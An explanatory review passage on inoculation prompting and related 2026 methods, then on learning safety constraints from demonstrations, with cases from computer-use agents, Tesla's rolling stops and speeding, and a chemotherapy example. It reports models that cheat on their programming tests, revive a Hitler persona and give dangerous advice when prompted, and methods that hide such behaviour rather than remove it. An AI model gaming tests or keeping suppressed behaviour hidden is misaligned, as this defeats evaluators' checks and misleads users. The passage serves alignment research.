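Inoculation prompting, the third method, could make some cases worse. One data set contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the trained model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies to a question in the format of those examples. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut this to 1% or less in most runs. But when the prompt was used again afterward, the rate was nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. Training on the model's own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, weakened such cues for some models but did not reliably remove them.

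Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, show that any fixed prompt in training can tie what the model learns, including the skill the engineer wanted, to that prompt. Varying the prompt's wording reduces this effect. The effect also makes the early successes harder to interpret.

Several methods from 2026 are designed to keep the benefit without the cue. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) identify a few clean examples, 5% of the data in their main tests, and repeat them until they make up a quarter of the training data. They give these examples varied ordinary prompts and use the inoculation prompt only for the rest. In six setups, this produced less of the unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts than plain inoculation did, and preserved more of the wanted behaviour. It also preserved far more of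 the wanted behaviour than training on the clean 5% alone, so keeping the bad examples helped here. Mistaking bad examples for clean ones did a lot of harm, but the opposite mistake did little, so an engineer with an imperfect classifier should accept only the clearest cases as clean.

Riché, Tan and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that produces the unwanted behaviour. They attach it during training and discard it afterwards. This worked even where the model would refuse a request for the behaviour, and it left fewer accidental cues. Across nine setups, the adapters had the best observed trade-offs, but the uncertainty was too large to tell by how much.

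Africa and Holmes invent a word and teach the model that it stands for the unwanted behaviour. They then use the word as the inoculation prompt, and afterwards delete it from the vocabulary so that no user can type it. The table shows one of their experiments, in which a model called OLMo learned from programs that cheat on their tests. GRAFT, another team's method, confines what the model learns from flagged examples to extra weights, then deletes those weights.

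| Method | Cheating, not requested | Cheating, requested | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 87.1% | 93.6% | not given |
| Dymkiewicz and colleagues | 5.7% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Invented word | 5.6% | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| GRAFT | 4.7% | 5.0% | 49.9% |

Each step towards removing the cheating also removed some of the skill. Results differed between models, and Gemma still cheated 74% of the time on request, even with the invented word. The method also failed against flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. An automated search for prompts that had access to the weights brought dangerous advice back in two of three models.

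Teaching the meaning of such a word before fine-tuning has been less successful. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing a special "quarantine" mode in which AI systems misbehave. After fine-tuning on risky advice in that mode, the model gave risky advice outside it in 21% of answers, compared with 49% without the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked better, and the documents did not reliably help when the experiment was repeated on a smaller and a larger model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that training on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against the misalignment that comes from learning to cheat.

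### Agents that learn from recorded computer use

Computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, are closer to the driving case. The state is the instruction and what the screen shows, and the actions are clicks and keystrokes. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) reports that many such systems start with behaviour cloning from human demonstrations and struggle with compounding errors on long tasks.

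Recordings can be plentiful. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos. Training on them raised the success rate on a standard set of computer tasks from 9.3% to 15.8%. *Work2Skill* (2026) turned 350 selected demonstrations into written instructions, which helped four models more than the other methods tested did.

Both main results are success rates, which don't measure whether an agent picked up a demonstrator's bad habits. People who record tutorials may click through security warnings, reuse passwords or skip backups and still complete the task. Some of these actions are easy to define, so an engineer could penalize them or block them with a filter, as in driving. Harmful clicks on "Send" are harder to define, because the harm depends on what the message contains and who receives it.

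## Who decides which demonstrated actions count as unsafe?

A driver comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The lane is 3.2 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the first metre, and the car is 1.8 metres wide, so passing within the lane would leave a gap of 40 centimetres. The driver waits until the road ahead is clear, then crosses the line by about a metre and passes with a gap of 1.5 metres.

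Whether a program treats crossing the line to overtake as unsafe depends on somebody's judgement. A safety filter forbids it if an engineer wrote a rule against crossing the line. In offline reinforcement learning, the person labelling the data decides whether the step is marked 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe). When people rank demonstrations, someone who cycles to work might put the trip first, while someone who fears head-on collisions might put it last. Many constraint inference methods rely on the demonstrators' judgement and permit whatever any of them did. One careful overtaking manoeuvre then makes crossing the line acceptable, even on a blind bend if the data don't record how far the driver could see.

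Some traffic codes include an exception for passing cyclists. An engineer can copy it into a filter only if the car can measure the conditions the exception depends on, such as the cyclist's speed and the view ahead.

### Stop signs, programmed and learned

In October 2020, Tesla introduced a function called "rolling stop" in a test version of Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. According to Tesla's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to switch the function on. The car then rolled through all-way stops, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), only if it had a good view, it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

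Tesla's engineers had therefore programmed this behaviour, which is common among drivers but illegal. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function through a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries, but acknowledged in its filing that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear (Claims Journal, 2022).

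A larger recall, covering 362,758 vehicles, followed in February 2023. The problems included incomplete stops, driving straight from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits (Fortune, 2023). This recall also came before Tesla replaced its hand-written driving commands with a neural network, which Fortune (2025) dates to 2024.

A system that imitates human drivers can learn their rolling stops, even when regulators insist on full ones. When Tesla demonstrated an early version of its learned system in 2023, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that only 0.5% of people stop fully at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted, InsideEVs reported, though the car still rolled over the line at one junction. At Tesla's figure, an engineer who kept only the full stops would need two million recorded approaches to collect 10,000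 examples.

Learned exceptions are also harder to inspect. NHTSA could read the seven conditions, and Tesla could switch the function off. A network has no such list, so a regulator has to find out from tests or complaints when the network breaks a rule.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Tesla cars using FSD, in an inquiry that covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Most involved cars driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA has not established whether the cars learned this from people. Several incidents happened at one junction in Maryland, which suggests the cars had trouble reading a particular signal, since a habit copied from drivers would probably show up at many junctions. NHTSA asked Tesla for the causes in December 2025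 (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025), and Electrek reported in March 2026 that the investigation was still running.

Two other cases are also unresolved. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The petition includes three links to videos, and NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate fully. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company, has faced federal investigations since late 2025 over cars that failed to slow or stop properly for school buses. None of these US cases shows that a car broke a rule because the drivers in its training data did.

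### The law, good drivers or the people at risk

In Europe, the dispute over Tesla's FSD is about speeding. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026, with a setting that lets drivers choose how far the car may exceed the speed limit. In November, it approved Tesla's request to cut the largest permitted margin from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. Tesla programs this cap, but the speed the car chooses below it is presumably at least partly learned. EU countries may vote on 15 December on whether to approve the system across the bloc, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

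Sweden's transport authority wants the car to follow the written rule. In June it recommended voting against approval because of the speeding, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). The authority argues that letting an automated system systematically exceed limits could weaken the law and reduce the promised safety benefits of automation, as 周 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶可以超速？* ("May self-driving cars speed?"). There are good arguments for this position. A software setting that allows speeding affects every car that uses it, rather than a single driver's car. People crossing a road also rely on cars to drive at roughly the speed they expect. And elected governments, unlike the drivers in a data set, answer to the public for traffic laws.

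Written rules can miss situations that nobody foresaw, and strictly enforcing one rule can defeat the purpose of another. In the earlier pedestrian-crossing simulation, for example, enforcing only the acceleration limit led to more collisions.

Tesla argues for following what competent drivers do. *Article 39*, its case for exemptions from European rules, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and argues that some existing restrictions prevent the network from taking safe actions it has learned. One requested exemption would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. A car that drives much more slowly than everyone else can lead others to overtake dangerously, and a competent driver takes that into account.

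Tesla examined 708 European samples in which its car exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. But this comparison is evidence of safety only if the surrounding traffic is driving safely. If everyone drives at 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, a car that does the same passes the test.

The company's crash figures are more relevant. Cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and that drivers may choose to use FSD in easier conditions. The figures also include the benefit of a supervising driver and don't separate the effect of speeding from that of everything else the system does.

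"Competent" also needs a definition. Musk said at the 2023 demonstration that a lot of mediocre data does not improve driving, so Tesla has to decide whose driving is good enough to learn from. A company that selects its demonstrators sets a safety standard, even if it never writes one down.

The third possibility is to ask what the people affected would accept if they knew the facts and had time to think. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly proposed testing moral principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. Drivers supply the demonstrations, but this approach also considers the views of pedestrians, cyclists and children outside schools, who bear much of the risk. A blind pedestrian who listens for cars to stop has a good reason to object to rolling stops, however many drivers make them. Reflection can also support exceptions to traffic rules, since most cyclists would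 presumably rather have a driver cross the centre line than pass them 40 centimetres away.

This standard is much harder to turn into training data. Rankings usually record quick judgements of short clips. To find out what people would endorse on reflection, somebody has to decide whom to ask, what to tell them, and what to do if they still disagree.

### Putting a price on breaking a rule

Some researchers try to learn when people make exceptions. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, begin with the question of whether a driver should exceed the speed limit in an emergency. Their program does not sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones. It gives each rule a penalty P and looks for the penalties that best explain the demonstrations when the reward is

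reward with rules = reward without rules − P.

The penalty discourages breaking a rule but doesn't rule it out. In the tests on a nine-by-nine grid, each straight move adds 4 to a route's total and breaking a rule adds 50, and the best route is the one with the lowest total. Ignoring the random movement errors that the tests also simulate, the best route obeys the rule if the detour takes 12 extra straight moves, which add 48, but breaks it if the detour takes 13, which add 52.

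The program then combines two policies, one that pursues the goal and ignores the rules, and one that takes the learned penalties into account. The simplest combination is a weighted average of their action probabilities:

p(a) = w · p_goal(a) + (1 − w) · p_rules(a).

Glazier and colleagues show that a weighted average of the two policies can't reproduce people's tendency to choose a compromise. Suppose the goal policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rules policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The middle action then has a probability of 1/3 for every w, and one of the other actions is always at least as likely. So they also use a psychological model of decision-making, in which attention switches at random between the goal and the rules, and preferences build up until the program chooses an action. Here w sets how often the goal and the rules each get attention.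 In 100 randomly generated grids, this version took shorter routes and broke fewer rules than the weighted average.

Software computed the demonstrations in these experiments, and tests with human decision-makers were still only planned, so the claim that the trade-offs are human-like rests on the psychological theory. The researchers tried values of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 rather than learning it from behaviour. Such tests can show how many violations each value leads to and how much time it saves, but someone still has to choose a value.

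Learning the penalty for an unsafe action from real drivers would still involve a choice about whose judgment to use. If drivers roll through a stop sign to save three seconds, the program will infer that they assign a small penalty to doing so. It will not learn what penalty the pedestrians at that junction would have chosen.

### When doctors' records disagree

Demonstrators can differ because they want different things or because they disagree about what is acceptable. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, deal with different goals. Their method, MOCI, repeats three steps:

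1. It estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each of K types of person.
2. It adjusts the preferences of each type to fit the demonstrations it probably produced.
3. It forbids unvisited places much as Scobee and Sastry's method does, but judges each one by the behaviour of the whole group.

In a small grid, one type of simulated walker preferred grass, another preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI recovered both preferences from ten unlabelled routes of each type and marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary tiles that neither type had a reason to visit. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error for constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods.

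Separating the types probably explains little of that improvement. In another test, on 50 random sets of demonstrations, the error was 0.027 when the program assumed one type and 0.023 when it assumed two, a small difference compared with the variation between sets. An engineer also has to specify the number of types in advance. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that MOCI cannot infer a rule that people usually follow but sometimes break, such as a speed limit.

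One proposed future use of MOCI is in cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in what they want. Some would accept severe side effects for a chance to live longer, while others would prefer a better quality of life. MOCI has not been tested in medicine, but a hypothetical case shows what would happen if doctors also disagreed about the limits.

Suppose two doctors each have 50 patients who develop severe side effects from chemotherapy, and a guideline requires a lower dose in such cases. Doctor B lowers the dose for all 50. Doctor A keeps 20 patients on the full dose because they asked for the best chance of a longer life. The standard of safety then depends on how the engineer uses the records:

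- **The guideline as a fixed rule.** A filter rejects all 20 of Doctor A's exceptions, whatever the patients wanted.
- **A rule inferred by MOCI.** The full dose appears in the records, so MOCI cannot forbid it for anyone. The result would be the same if all 20 decisions had been mistakes.
- **A limit at the doctors' average.** The learner may use the full dose in 20% of cases. If its reward is tumour shrinkage, it will choose the patients whose tumours shrink most, who may not be the ones who asked.

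Constraint inference can also make the opposite error. If the hospital didn't stock a certain drug and so neither doctor prescribed it, the method may classify the drug as forbidden.

Recording each patient's wishes would let a program learn the exception Doctor A was making. Asking for informed consent is also a practical way to get patients to reflect before accepting a risk. But the medical profession may decide that some doses are too dangerous even for a willing patient, and the records cannot show where that limit should be.

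The records can help answer questions of fact if the patients on each dose are otherwise comparable. If patients on the full dose lived no longer than those on the lower one, Doctor A's exception loses its justification. If they lived three months longer but spent one of those months in hospital, different patients could reasonably make different choices.
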